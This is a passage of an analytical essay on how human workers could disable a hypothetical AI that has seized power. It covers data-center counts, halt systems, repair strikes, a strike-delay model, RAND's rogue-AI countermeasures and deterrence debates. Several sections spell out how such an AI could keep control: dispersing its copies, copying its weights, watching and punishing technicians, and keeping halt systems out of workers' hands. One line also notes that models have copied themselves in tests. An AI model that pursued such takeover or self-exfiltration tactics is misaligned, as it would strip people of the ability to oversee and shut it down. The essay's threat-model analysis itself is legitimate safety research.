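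Famous accidents are also unusually bad. Sentivel recorded nine incidents at Amazon over ninety days, and they took an average of 1.8 hours to resolve. Thousands of data centers had no fire in 2025. Daejeon and Northern Virginia show how much harm one failure can do, but using them to estimate how often data centers fail would be like using Nat Turner's revolt alone to estimate the risk to slaveholders.

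### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

The owner of a data center can also stop healthy machines on purpose. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company lost twelve days of that work, but the pause did not destroy any buildings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

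Enslaved people never had anything like a central halt system for their masters, so to stop every slaveholder in Virginia they would have had to reach more than 50,000 individuals. A halt system that covered all of an AI's running copies would be a common cause of failure that people had built deliberately. A single order to it could stop every copy in less than a minute without hurting anyone.

Workers under an AI ruler probably would not control such a halt system. OpenAI can give a halt order because it owns the models and its staff and software carry out its decisions. An AI ruler would have taken over that authority. It might keep the system to stop malfunctioning copies of itself, or let a few trusted human allies control it, but it would have little reason to give control to technicians who might want to shut the ruler down altogether. If people wanted workers to have that power, they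 would have to arrange it before an AI ruled them.

Companies in the Gulf already have a milder version of this worry. Oracle executive Cormac Watters said in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that customers always begin by raising sovereignty, including "who has the big kill switch". They are concerned about foreign suppliers and governments, but they can still choose a different supplier, an option the subjects of an AI ruler might not have.

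Workers would still have some control over individual sites. In the Emirates, the fire department made the decisions to cut and restore power to the first building. Firefighters and electricians have to be able to cut power for their own safety. An AI that relied on people for this work could not easily take that ability away, although it could watch them use it and punish them afterwards. Cutting power at one of twenty sites would leave nineteen running, so crews at all twenty would have to act at nearly the same time to match the effect of a central halt order.

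Switching a data center off also does less lasting harm than wrecking it. That would suit workers who wanted better pay or treatment, because they could offer to switch it back on, as the Ulster strikers could with the power stations. It would suit them less if they wanted to end the AI's rule, because they would have to keep control of the building for as long as anyone outside wanted the AI back.

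### Workers already inside the building

Outside attacks have made owners more secretive. Watters said that Oracle was reluctant to say where all its data centers in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia were, in case "bad actors" worked it out. Secrecy might hide a building from a foreign air force, but an AI ruler that moved its servers to secret locations would still have to tell its maintenance crews where to go.

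EnterpriseAM reports that the Emirates may spread a planned five-gigawatt AI campus over more of the country. This would limit how much hardware one missile could destroy or one crew of workers could reach. But more sites would probably need more workers in total, so more people would have access to some part of the AI. An AI that feared its own workers might prefer fewer, larger sites that it could watch closely, even though an enemy could find them more easily.

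Workers may not be able to do as much damage as the strikes did, because they do not have missiles. The accidents are a better guide to the harm that can come from inside a data center. In Daejeon, a single accident during maintenance put hundreds of systems out of service for weeks. Someone who intended harm might do more, but would first have to avoid being noticed.

Data centers already restrict entry and watch the people inside. Connor Martin, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Stokel-Walker that most of the industry's security standards focus on limiting physical access. An AI ruler could also monitor every technician through a head-mounted camera. This might deter deliberate damage, but it would do less to prevent honest mistakes. If the AI punished mistakes as sabotage, even careful workers would have a reason to hide problems, and the AI might learn about dangerous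 faults too late.

The workers could gain leverage from accidents just by refusing to repair what broke. If an accident disabled each of an AI's twenty sites once every ten years on average, independently of the others, and nobody repaired the damage, the AI would lose about two sites in the first year and half of them in about seven years. This is very slow compared with the fourteen days it took to bring down Northern Ireland's Executive, and the AI could use the time to train replacements. Refusing everyday maintenance as well would speed up the losses, though it is hard to say by how much.

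Technicians who refused to make repairs would have far more power if a single cause had stopped every site. The workers who restarted Amazon's services in October 2025 wanted them running again, and their employers paid them to work through the night. An AI ruler's technicians might want it to stay off. With no copies running, the AI could not offer them more money or direct unskilled replacements. Unless it had human allies who could do the repairs, the technicians could keep it off by staying at home.

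## Counts of sites and models of destroying them

The number of technicians who would have to stay at home depends on how many sites an AI ruler uses and how much hardware each one holds. The earlier examples used twenty equal sites to keep the arithmetic simple. Today's AI computing probably runs at several hundred sites, some far larger than others.

### How the hardware is spread

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers. In late November 2026 it covered 99 sites, with 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The largest site has 1,246 megawatts for computing, and the next four have between 636 and 1,037 megawatts each. These five sites hold about 28% of the computing capacity in the database, and the other 94 average 120 megawatts.

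Epoch counts neighboring buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator. At one of the largest sites, each building has a capacity of about 147 megawatts, so a campus with a gigawatt of total power might have seven such buildings. A fire in one would leave most of the campus running, unless it also damaged something all the buildings shared.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. If capacity is roughly proportional to power, the largest site holds a little under 4% of the world's AI computing capacity and the five largest hold about 13%.

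Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 megawatts. If they average 50 megawatts, there are about 370 of them, and if they average 20, there are more than 900. AI hardware is therefore in hundreds of places, perhaps a thousand, whereas the United States had nearly 400,000 slaveholders in 1860.

Because a few sites are so large, the 99 in the database spread the risk only about as well as forty equal sites would. Suppose again that workers disable each site independently with probability 0.5. An AI that needed a quarter of its hardware to keep control would fall below that level in about 0.03% of revolts with forty equal sites, compared with 0.6% with twenty. But an AI that needed 60% of its hardware would fall short 87% of the time with forty sites, compared with 75% with twenty. Having more sites makes the result of a revolt more predictable, which helps the AI only if it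 can rule with less than the half of its hardware that an average revolt would leave.

The sites also have few owners. Five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. An AI ruler would presumably have taken control from those companies but might still run their management software. One fault in that software could then affect a company's sites in many places at once. The timing fault at Amazon in October 2025 affected sites across one region.

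The hardware is just as concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Estimates for China vary with what researchers count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world total.

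If twenty equal sites followed these shares, about fourteen would be in the United States. An AI ruler that needed twelve sites would lose control if American workers shut down all the sites in their country. One that needed only five could stay in control using the six abroad, so American workers would need help from people in other countries to stop it.

A new AI ruler might not begin with all of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing together used less than half. The rest ran other companies' models, advertising systems and scientific work. An AI that took control of one developer could run only a limited number of copies until it took over hardware owned by others.

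The largest sites are growing about as fast as the world total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, doubling about every seven and a half months. An analyst at BloombergNEF counts 831 data center construction sites, including ones that will not run AI (Arnold 2026, *AI data center build advances at full speed*). More than 23 gigawatts of capacity was under construction in September 2025, about three quarters of it in the United States.

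### Factories and replacement times

Chip factories are more concentrated than data centers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, one company fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of the fast memory used with them, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Ten or fewer factories do the most advanced chipmaking and packaging.

Workers in those factories could stop almost all supply of new chips, but the AI would keep running on the chips it already had. The *Methodology* for Epoch AI's chip sales estimates gives a typical chip lifespan of three to six years, slightly less than AI Impacts' five to seven. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that people disagree about the exact figure.

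Most of the hardware is also new. If the stock triples every year, two thirds of it is less than a year old and only a ninth is more than two years old. If every chip lasts exactly three years and the factories stop today, the AI loses about a ninth of its hardware in the first year, another two ninths in the second, and the remaining two thirds in the third. If chips last six years, it takes four years to lose the first ninth.

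A strike at the chip factories would therefore take effect far more slowly than one at the data centers. The AI could use those years to train new factory workers, although Lee thinks restarting the factories without their current staff might take decades. If he is right, the factory workers have the most leverage over the AI in the long run but almost none in the first year.

Replacing a wrecked data center takes less time than replacing the chip industry. Companies now build some of the largest AI data centers in less than two years, starting from empty land. Under Epoch's cost model, a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, including $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utilities. Replacing the largest site would cost about $47 billion at that rate.

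If the building survives, an operator with spare servers can recover much sooner. Epoch AI reports that one cloud company took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and had cut that to weeks by the end of the year. Power equipment can take much longer to replace, because manufacturers build large transformers to order and a buyer may wait years for one. An AI ruler that lost only servers might therefore recover within months, but losing its substations could leave thousands of working chips without power.

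All of these times depend on people being willing to do the work. Truck drivers and crane operators have to bring a new transformer to the site, and electricians have to connect it. If they refuse, the AI gains nothing from having ordered the transformer early.

### How long a site might run without repairs

Technicians could also leave everything intact and stop fixing what breaks. Published chip lifespans are only a rough guide to how long the chips would then last, and may be too short, because owners often replace chips that still work. Epoch AI found that a leading chip typically stays in use for training the most advanced models for 3.9 years after its release, and that many chips do other work after that.

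Taken at face value, an average life of three to six years with random failures means a site loses between 15% and 28% of its chips in the first year. One of Nvidia's current server systems, which links 72 GPUs, would have a GPU failure every two to four weeks.

The loss of computing could be much larger than the loss of chips. If a server with eight chips stops as soon as one of them fails, only 7% to 26% of such servers are still working after a year. But if software can move the work to the remaining chips, the AI loses little more than the failed chips. A capable AI would have good reason to write such software before antagonizing its technicians.

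Cooling and power equipment might fail before most of the chips do, and a single failure there can stop a whole building. Operators install spares for this reason, but a spare protects a site for long only if somebody repairs the part that failed. Suppose a site has ten essential machines, each with a spare running beside it, and each machine lasts five years on average. If technicians repair every failure within a week, both machines in one of the ten pairs will be broken at the same time about once in 65 years. If nobody repairs anything, there is an even chance that both machines in at least one pair will have failed within eighteen months.

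The figures for the machines are invented, and a real site might have hundreds of these parts, or better ones. The gap between eighteen months and 65 years is large because, when repairs are made, the second machine has to fail during the one week the first is out of order. The same spares that make a well-maintained data center extremely reliable would keep an abandoned one running for perhaps a year or two. A refusal to make repairs would then disable sites faster than the accidents described earlier, which took about seven years to disable half of an AI's sites, but the AI would still have many months to find other workers.

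A site also needs people for work that cannot wait so long, such as refueling generators during a blackout or dealing with a leak. An AI ruler might go months without such an emergency or have one on the first day.

### How many people would have to stop

A data center needs few people for its size. Suppose, for illustration, that each of Epoch's 99 sites has 200 people who can reach the servers, the cooling or the power supply. That makes about 20,000 people at sites that hold roughly half of the world's AI computing. If Cotra is right that today's AIs need tens of millions of workers, fewer than one in 500 of those workers could disable the hardware directly and quickly.

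Under the same assumption, about a thousand people work at the five largest sites. Even if those sites had five times as many staff as the others, 5,000 people would have access to 28% of the capacity in the database. The rebels in Jamaica numbered at least 20,000 and damaged a tenth of the sugar estates.

A workforce of 20,000 is also small enough for the AI to choose and watch carefully. At the 2022 price of $10 an hour for each AI watcher, watching all of them would cost $200,000 an hour, which is trivial compared with the cost of the buildings. The AI could also pay them very well and house them apart from everybody else, which would put them in the position of La Boétie's archers.

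An AI ruler could handpick and richly reward the people with access to its hardware, whereas no slaveholder could have done this for everyone who handled a hoe or a kitchen fire. Far fewer people would have access to the hardware, but that access would be far more valuable to rebels than access to one master.

### A model of strikes on AI hardware

A quantitative model of strikes between the United States and China estimates how long losing hardware would delay a country racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The model concerns missiles and other state attacks, but it is useful here because it accounts for both the loss of sites and their replacement.

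The model begins with a target, the amount of *effective compute* an AI project needs to reach a milestone such as superintelligence. Effective compute combines the quantity of hardware with the efficiency of the software. If researchers find a way to train an equally good AI with half as many calculations, the effective compute of the same chips doubles.

The model then forecasts how much hardware each country will have if nobody attacks. It takes global growth from an existing forecast and uses Epoch's data to divide the hardware among countries and sites. China's share falls from about 14% of the world total to 9% by the time of the strike because the model assumes that the United States will partly cut off imports, smuggling and rented access.

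Software improves faster when researchers have more chips for experiments, and the third part of the model represents this. A strike that destroys chips therefore slows research as well as training. But researchers keep the methods they have already discovered, so the strike cannot undo earlier progress.

Finally, the model removes hardware to represent a strike and recalculates the date when the country reaches its target. The delay is the difference between the new date and the original one. The user can change how much hardware the strike destroys, whether it also hits the chip supply chain, whether attacks continue, and whether the government gathers the surviving chips into one project.

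The minimal strikes hit either the largest data centers or the supply chain. Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's present hardware causes very little delay, since companies install more hardware each year than they did the year before. The maximum delay from striking the supply chain is nearly ten times as long. Supply chain strikes work best early on, because by the time powerful AI systems appear, most of the chips needed for the last step are already running.

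The first kind of strike does so little because hardware is growing so fast: the world's stock tripled in 2025. Suppose a country has 100 units and expects to have 300 a year from now. A strike destroys 90 units, but the factories deliver the next 200 on schedule. The country is back at 100 units in about seven months. After a year it has 210 units instead of 300, about four months behind its plan. If its planned stock triples again in the second year, it ends that year only about five weeks behind.

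In the medium scenario, the attacker hits both the data centers and the supply chain. The longest delay is not much longer than from hitting the supply chain alone, but a strike remains effective until later in the race. The country has lost most of its existing hardware, so it depends more on future chips, which the attack has also made scarce.

In the maximal scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of the hardware and then, indefinitely, 90% of whatever the defender adds each month. This delays the target much more than any single strike, because few new chips are made and most of those are lost soon after the defender installs them.

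The results suggest that an attack would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years, and by no more than three in any scenario where it comes in the last year of development. The attack would have to hit several dozen sites and factories, some of them several times because they consist of separate buildings.

The defender can also recover much of the loss by pooling its chips. In the model, the government gives 90% of the surviving hardware, and 90% of everything built later, to the leading company, which uses all of it for AI research. Pooling nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike. After a minimal strike on the supply chain, it can leave the leading project with more hardware than it would have had without an attack.

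An example shows how that result can happen. Suppose the leading project uses 10% of its country's chips for research, and a strike destroys 80% of all the country's chips. If the project then pools 90% of the surviving chips, it has 18% of the original number, almost twice what it had before.

### Workers who refuse to rebuild

Every scenario includes rebuilding. The model assumes that the defending country keeps to its construction plans whatever the cost, even though private investors might hesitate to put more money into buildings that an enemy is bombing. It also assumes that electricians, drivers and engineers keep going to work. This second assumption is reasonable for a country under foreign attack, since Iran's strikes did not stop construction in the Gulf and people often work harder for a government at war.

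This assumption would fail in a general revolt, because the rebels would be the people needed to do the repairs. In the earlier example, the country had 10 units left after the strike and recovered because 200 more arrived during the next year. If none arrive, it still has only those 10 a year later, minus any that have broken. The delay would then last as long as the rebels refuse to work.

Most revolts would be partial. If half of the planned hardware still arrives, the country is back at 100 units in about eleven months instead of seven. If only a tenth arrives, recovery takes about 25 months. These figures assume that output falls in proportion to the number of workers who refuse. That probably underestimates the effect of a revolt, because deliveries may stop entirely when one group that nobody can replace stops work.

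To end the supply of hardware, a revolt would have to involve workers in more than one country, because most of the data centers are in the United States and most of the advanced chip factories are abroad. American technicians could shut down 72% of the hardware, but if factory workers abroad kept making chips, the AI could send them to a country where people were still willing to install them. If only the factory workers stopped work, the AI would keep almost all of its present capacity for years.

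The AI could also force people to rebuild, as Jamaica's planters did, if its remaining hardware could still direct police, soldiers or armed machines. That would depend largely on how much capacity it lost in the first days, before it could organize anything.

The model is a poor guide here because it measures the delay in reaching a research goal. A four-month delay hardly matters to a project that is expected to take several years. But an AI ruler that loses 90% of its running copies for four months has to govern with the remaining 10%, while its workers know that it is short of copies. Northern Ireland's Executive fell in fourteen days, so four months in that position might be enough to end an AI's rule, even though the loss would be almost nothing by the model's measure.

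The AI would have a version of the pooling defense. If it normally used a tenth of the world's chips to rule and left the rest to businesses, hospitals and scientists, it could lose 90% of all chips and keep governing by taking over the remaining ones. Everyone who had relied on those chips would lose service at the same time, which could bring new people into the revolt. An AI that already used most of the chips to rule would have few others to take over.

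Early action is more effective in both the strike model and the historical cases. An attack on the supply chain delays a project most when it comes before the hardware exists. Workers who feared an AI ruler would likewise have far more power while the data centers were under construction than after the AI had several years' supply of chips. But they would also have less evidence that the AI was dangerous, and it is hard to persuade people to give up good jobs over something that has not happened yet.

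### Three global measures against a widespread AI

A revolt at a few dozen sites would not reach an AI that had spread to computers worldwide. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three extreme measures the United States could take quickly and alone if such an AI threatened the government or humanity, and finds none reliable.

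A nuclear explosion in space produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics over a wide area without killing people directly. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The amount of damage to computers indoors is uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and data centers may have similar protection.

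The pulse would probably do more harm to power grids than to the chips inside buildings. People need the grid too, so Vermeer requires that an attack reduce the AI's ability to threaten humanity more than humanity's ability to respond. Other nuclear powers would also have to believe that the explosions were not the start of a war. Vermeer thinks these conditions make such an attack very unattractive in all but the worst circumstances.

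Shutting down the internet would make it harder for an AI to spread and for its copies at different sites to coordinate as one ruler. But the internet has many routes and operators around the world, so Vermeer doubts that anyone could shut it down completely. The attempt would also disrupt essential services, and copies already running would continue to run wherever they had power.

The third measure is to release specialized AI programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computers or hunt it down. Nobody has built a program that could reliably do this. Such a program might fail against a more capable AI, or escape control and become a second problem. Vermeer concludes that governments need to plan together before a crisis and should put most of their effort into preventing one.

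Vermeer assumes that the rogue AI can survive without human maintainers, which makes it a harder target than an AI ruler that depends on workers. If a pulse damaged half of its machines, it could still repair them. A dependent AI would need people to do that, and after such an attack people would have their own water pumps and hospitals to repair first.

Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centers, and leaves out strikes on power or computing infrastructure because a first look suggested they would be difficult to carry out worldwide. That is a good reason to set strikes aside for one government acting alone from outside. Workers, however, are already at every site and would not need missiles or anyone else's permission, though they would face the collective action problem.

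The RAND paper is therefore strong evidence that an AI would be very hard to remove once it could maintain itself and had spread around the world, but weak evidence about the period before that, when the AI would still depend on a few hundred large buildings and the people in them.

### Whether states could threaten each other's AI projects

Some strategists think governments will exploit the vulnerability of AI hardware against one another. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. They expect that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival might then dominate everyone else. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by the policy institute IAPS, describes their forecast that countries would sabotage foreign AI data centers with cyberattacks, or even bomb the computing and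 energy infrastructure behind them. If each side knew this, each might hold back from trying to build superintelligence alone.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. The comparison depends partly on the physical claim that AI projects are easy to disable and hard to protect.

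Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question that claim. They argue that a nuclear strike will almost certainly devastate its target, but that nobody knows how well an attack on an AI project would work. Owners can rebuild data centers or move training to other buildings. Better methods for splitting training among distant sites would make a project less dependent on any one site. A determined government might also put its data centers underground or in other places that are hard to attack.

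They also doubt that a rival could identify its targets. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but a government might hide a data center, and an outsider who found it could still misjudge what the AI inside could do. A country able to destroy a rival's hardware might also hold back for fear of retaliation. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

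Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that advanced AI projects are vulnerable now, whatever might become possible later. The hardware costs billions of dollars, and the buildings are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. A powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A project could try to protect itself against all of this, but the time and money required would slow it down in the race with its rivals.

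The site counts support Hendrycks and Khoja's view of the present. A site that uses more than a gigawatt is hard to hide, and Epoch finds such sites with images that anyone can buy. But Epoch acknowledges that it misses many smaller sites, so Wildeford and Delaney may be right about a project that can run on scattered hardware.

The strike model mostly supports Wildeford and Delaney on rebuilding, because a race continues after even very large attacks. However, Hendrycks and Khoja do not need a permanent halt. They hope the threat of sabotage will hold back dangerous projects for some years, until governments can agree on a system of inspection. A delay of one to five years might be long enough for that, but a few months would not be.

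Technicians would still have to enter an underground data center, but a single guarded entrance would make it easier to search them and keep everyone else out. Burying the hardware would probably reduce the number of people who could harm it without removing the danger from technicians.

Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that a threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace an attack to the country that made it. Workers would also benefit from being hard to trace, particularly if the damage looked like an ordinary fault. A state that cannot identify its attacker may hesitate to retaliate for fear of bombing the wrong country, but an AI ruler might punish a whole crew, as the Roman senate did with the four hundred slaves of Pedanius.

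Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states keep their AI projects visible to each other and avoid protecting them in ways that rivals would see as a serious escalation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by contrast, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking it. Spare capacity and well-protected sites would deter a foreign enemy, but an AI that seized control would inherit them, and people would have a better chance of stopping it if governments had deliberately left the hardware exposed.

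The chance to destroy an AI ruler's sites might not last. The AI would have no reason to honor an agreement to stay vulnerable, and it would probably start protecting its sites as soon as it could. It would need builders and electricians to do the work, and they would know where everything was.

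## Technical evidence on copies, backups and the hardware to run them

An AI that could not yet fortify its buildings could copy its weights to other places. Preserving the weights this way would be easy, but the AI could not govern without running them. After an attack, an AI ruler might have only a stored file, a few running copies as well, or enough capacity to go on ruling. Storing the file takes a disk, and running a copy takes a server. Ruling might take anything from a few racks of servers to several of the world's largest data centers.

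### From a file to a running copy

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. To run the model, chips have to hold the whole file in their fast memory. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes of this memory, which leaves 128 gigabytes for the temporary data that each running copy stores about its current task.

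Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released on October 29, 2026 for anyone to download, is very close to this example. According to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), it has about 1.05 trillion parameters and takes up just over a terabyte. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that all the examples in Mistral's instructions use eight chips. The model uses only about 52 billion parameters for each token, a piece of text slightly shorter than an average word. This saves much calculation but no memory, because each token may need different parameters, so all of them have to be ready.

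Developers can shrink the file by recording each number less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a version of about 610 gigabytes runs on four of Nvidia's newer chips. Outside programmers have made a 298-gigabyte version. Spider's Web also reports that the model, presumably a smaller version, ran on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. It produced about 15 tokens a second, several times faster than people talk. An ordinary gaming computer has far too little memory to run it.

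The Chinese company Moonshot released a larger model, Kimi K3, in July. *Kimi K3* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, at about half a byte each. A user's report on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, describes running the 1.56-terabyte file on sixteen chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Starting the model took 13 minutes. One common program for running models used too much memory to work on those chips, and another worked only after the user made two fixes.

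A stored file is therefore of little use without compatible software and someone who can get it working. An AI with even one copy running elsewhere might do this itself over a network, but if no copies are running, a person would have to do it.

The sixteen chips handled 54 requests at once, all using the same loaded weights. Once a server has loaded a model, each additional running copy needs only some working memory and a share of the chips' time. Because the copies share hardware, a worker who unplugs one server may stop dozens of them.

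### An illustration of the capacity needed to rule

Nobody knows how many running copies an AI would need to rule people. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI depends on ten million workers, that an eight-chip server runs 50 copies, and that each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts. Giving every worker a copy to watch and direct him would take 200,000 servers, with 1.6 million chips and 2.2 gigawatts. One copy for every 1,000 workers would take 200 servers, with 1,600 chips and 2.2 megawatts.

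The power figure is the most reliable of the three assumptions. Epoch AI finds that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, and Nvidia rates its H100 and H200 chips at 700 watts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses a similar figure, 1,500 watts per H100, in a worked example.

The number of copies per server depends heavily on how fast each copy has to think. In the Kimi K3 test, sixteen chips handled 54 requests, or 27 for every eight chips, but each request received only 2.7 tokens a second. That is about two words a second, probably too slow for a copy that has to watch a worker, think and then speak. With only eight requests, each ran about twice as fast. In SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, a set of speed tests, a 72-chip rack handled about 1,229 requests to a one-trillion-parameter model at the slowest of three speeds but only 28 at the fastest. If those requests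 used the whole rack, every eight chips handled about 137 requests at the slowest speed and three at the fastest.

Another test, AgentPerf, measures how many AI agents can work on recorded programming tasks at once. Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt on Nvidia's GB300 chips, roughly 20 times as many as on the older H200. The H200 would then support about 4,600 per megawatt, close to the roughly 4,500 assumed in the illustration. The match is partly luck, since Nvidia gives the twentyfold figure for a stricter speed requirement. A programming agent also pauses while its programs run, but a copy watching a technician might not.

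The table varies two of the assumptions for the same ten million workers. The middle row uses the 1860 United States ratio of about ten enslaved people per slaveholder.

| Workers per copy | 5 copies per server | 50 copies per server | 500 copies per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million chips, 22 GW | 1.6 million chips, 2.2 GW | 160,000 chips, 220 MW |
| 10 | 1.6 million chips, 2.2 GW | 160,000 chips, 220 MW | 16,000 chips, 22 MW |
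| 1,000 | 16,000 chips, 22 MW | 1,600 chips, 2.2 MW | 160 chips, 220 kW |

The largest figure is a hundred thousand times the smallest. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates a related quantity, with a narrower range. It compares the text that OpenAI's chips could produce in a day with the amount that would match a day of human work, and concludes that hardware equal to 480,000 H100s could do the work of about seven million people on tasks that AI can do. The 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million people, a factor of about 750. At those rates, ten million copies would need about 690,000 chips, with a range of 16,000 to 12 million. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support* (2026) estimates that the world's AI hardware could support only 6.8 million "AI workers" early this year, slightly fewer than Epoch's central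 estimate for OpenAI alone.

An AI would also have to rule people other than the workers. One copy for every 1,000 of the world's eight billion people would take about 1.3 million chips. An AI that had reached Cotra's milestone of a thousand workers with earpieces could give each of them a copy using only 20 servers, but it would still have to keep everyone else away from those servers.

The hardware needed will probably shrink. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes research finding that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If hardware needs fell as fast, the 2.2 gigawatts would become about 170 megawatts within a year. Hardware needs will probably fall more slowly, because part of the drop in cost comes from cheaper chips and lower prices. An AI might also use the savings to run more capable copies on the same hardware.

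### What each case means for dispersal

The two largest sites in Epoch's database together have about 2.3 gigawatts of computing capacity, just enough to run one copy of an AI for each of ten million workers. An AI that kept all its copies there could lose control if workers badly damaged either site. To judge how much safer it would be with its copies spread across more sites, we need to know how much spare hardware it has.

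Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. An H200 does about as many calculations as an H100, so the 1.6 million chips in the illustration are about a tenth of that total. Suppose an AI ruler controlled all 16 million, split equally among twenty sites, and workers had an independent 50% chance of disabling each site. The ruler would need any two sites to survive, and the chance of fewer than two surviving is about one in 50,000.

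But a new AI ruler might control only the hardware of the company that built it. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. An AI with only that much hardware would need 94% of it, or nineteen of twenty equal sites. The chance that at least nineteen survive the same revolt is also about one in 50,000, so the AI would almost certainly fall. Spreading the same chips over more sites would not help, so it would have to get more chips or watch people less closely.

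An AI that could rule with 2.2 megawatts of hardware would be much harder to disable. An average site in Epoch's database could hold more than fifty times that much, so the AI could keep a complete government at each of the 99 sites, and workers would have to disable them all. It could also leave those sites and put its 200 servers in 200 ordinary buildings. Each server would draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as nine average American homes. That is a lot for an office, but the building would be much harder to spot from the air than a gigawatt campus.

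Spare servers would also be affordable. If 600 servers were in separate buildings and a revolt had even odds of destroying each one, at least the 200 needed would almost certainly survive. At the $38 billion per gigawatt in Epoch's cost model, the 600 servers would cost about $255 million, while three times the 2.2 gigawatts would cost about $255 billion.

An AI running on desktop computers could become nearly as dispersed as a slaveholding class. Ten thousand machines like the Apple computer could run one copy each, enough for one per 1,000 workers. The machines might be in ten thousand homes. Someone in each home could unplug the machine there, but that would stop only one copy.

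An AI ruler could also move to another row of the table in an emergency. If an attack left it with 1% of the 1.6 million chips, it could still run one copy for every hundred workers. The workers might not know which of them it was still watching, just as Virginia's planters relied on people not knowing when a patrol would come. However, it would find out less about what workers were planning, just after they had learned that an attack could succeed.

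### Where the chips and open models are

Hundreds of large sites have suitable chips, and many more chips are waiting to be installed. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. The remaining four to eight million could replace the 1.6 million chips in the illustration at least twice, but they would do little to protect the AI if the people who install them went on strike.

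Weights are far more widely spread than chips. A model is *open-weight* if its developer lets the public download its weights. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* covered 13 significant developers of such models in 2025 and reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had become the most downloaded family in the world. Some Qwen models are small enough to run on cheap hardware. An AI ruler might use such models for routine monitoring and save a larger model for decisions.

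The biggest open models have grown quickly since then. In July 2026, NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reported that several Chinese developers had built models with more than a trillion parameters. DeepSeek and Meituan had reached 1.6 trillion before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones.

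If an AI ruler were an open-weight model, it would be practically impossible to erase, because people in many countries would have copies on disks that nobody could list, let alone collect. The strongest models are closed, though, and their developers keep the weights in relatively few places. A closed model that took power could make more copies, but workers would have a better chance of destroying them all if they acted before it copied itself.

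Researchers have found that some AI models can copy themselves to another computer in tests, where copying is easier than it would be against alert defenders.

Open weights could also help the rebels. People who relied on an AI ruler for medicine or logistics might be able to run an open model instead, which would make it easier to switch the ruler off. They would need their own hardware. If the ruler was itself an open-weight model, they would also need either a different model or a good reason to trust a copy of the ruler.

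### Training across distant sites

Training usually takes far more hardware than running one copy. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia processors, but four chips can run the model's smaller version. Companies usually put training chips close together because the chips have to exchange results constantly. An AI ruler that lost its largest sites might therefore still be able to govern but not to train a better model.

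Engineers have begun to loosen this limit by letting groups of chips work for longer between exchanges. In May 2025 the startup Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Computers owned by different people in many places produced practice answers, and a central group of machines used those answers to update the weights. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it was linking new data centers in Georgia and Wisconsin with a dedicated fiber network so they could work on the same training job.

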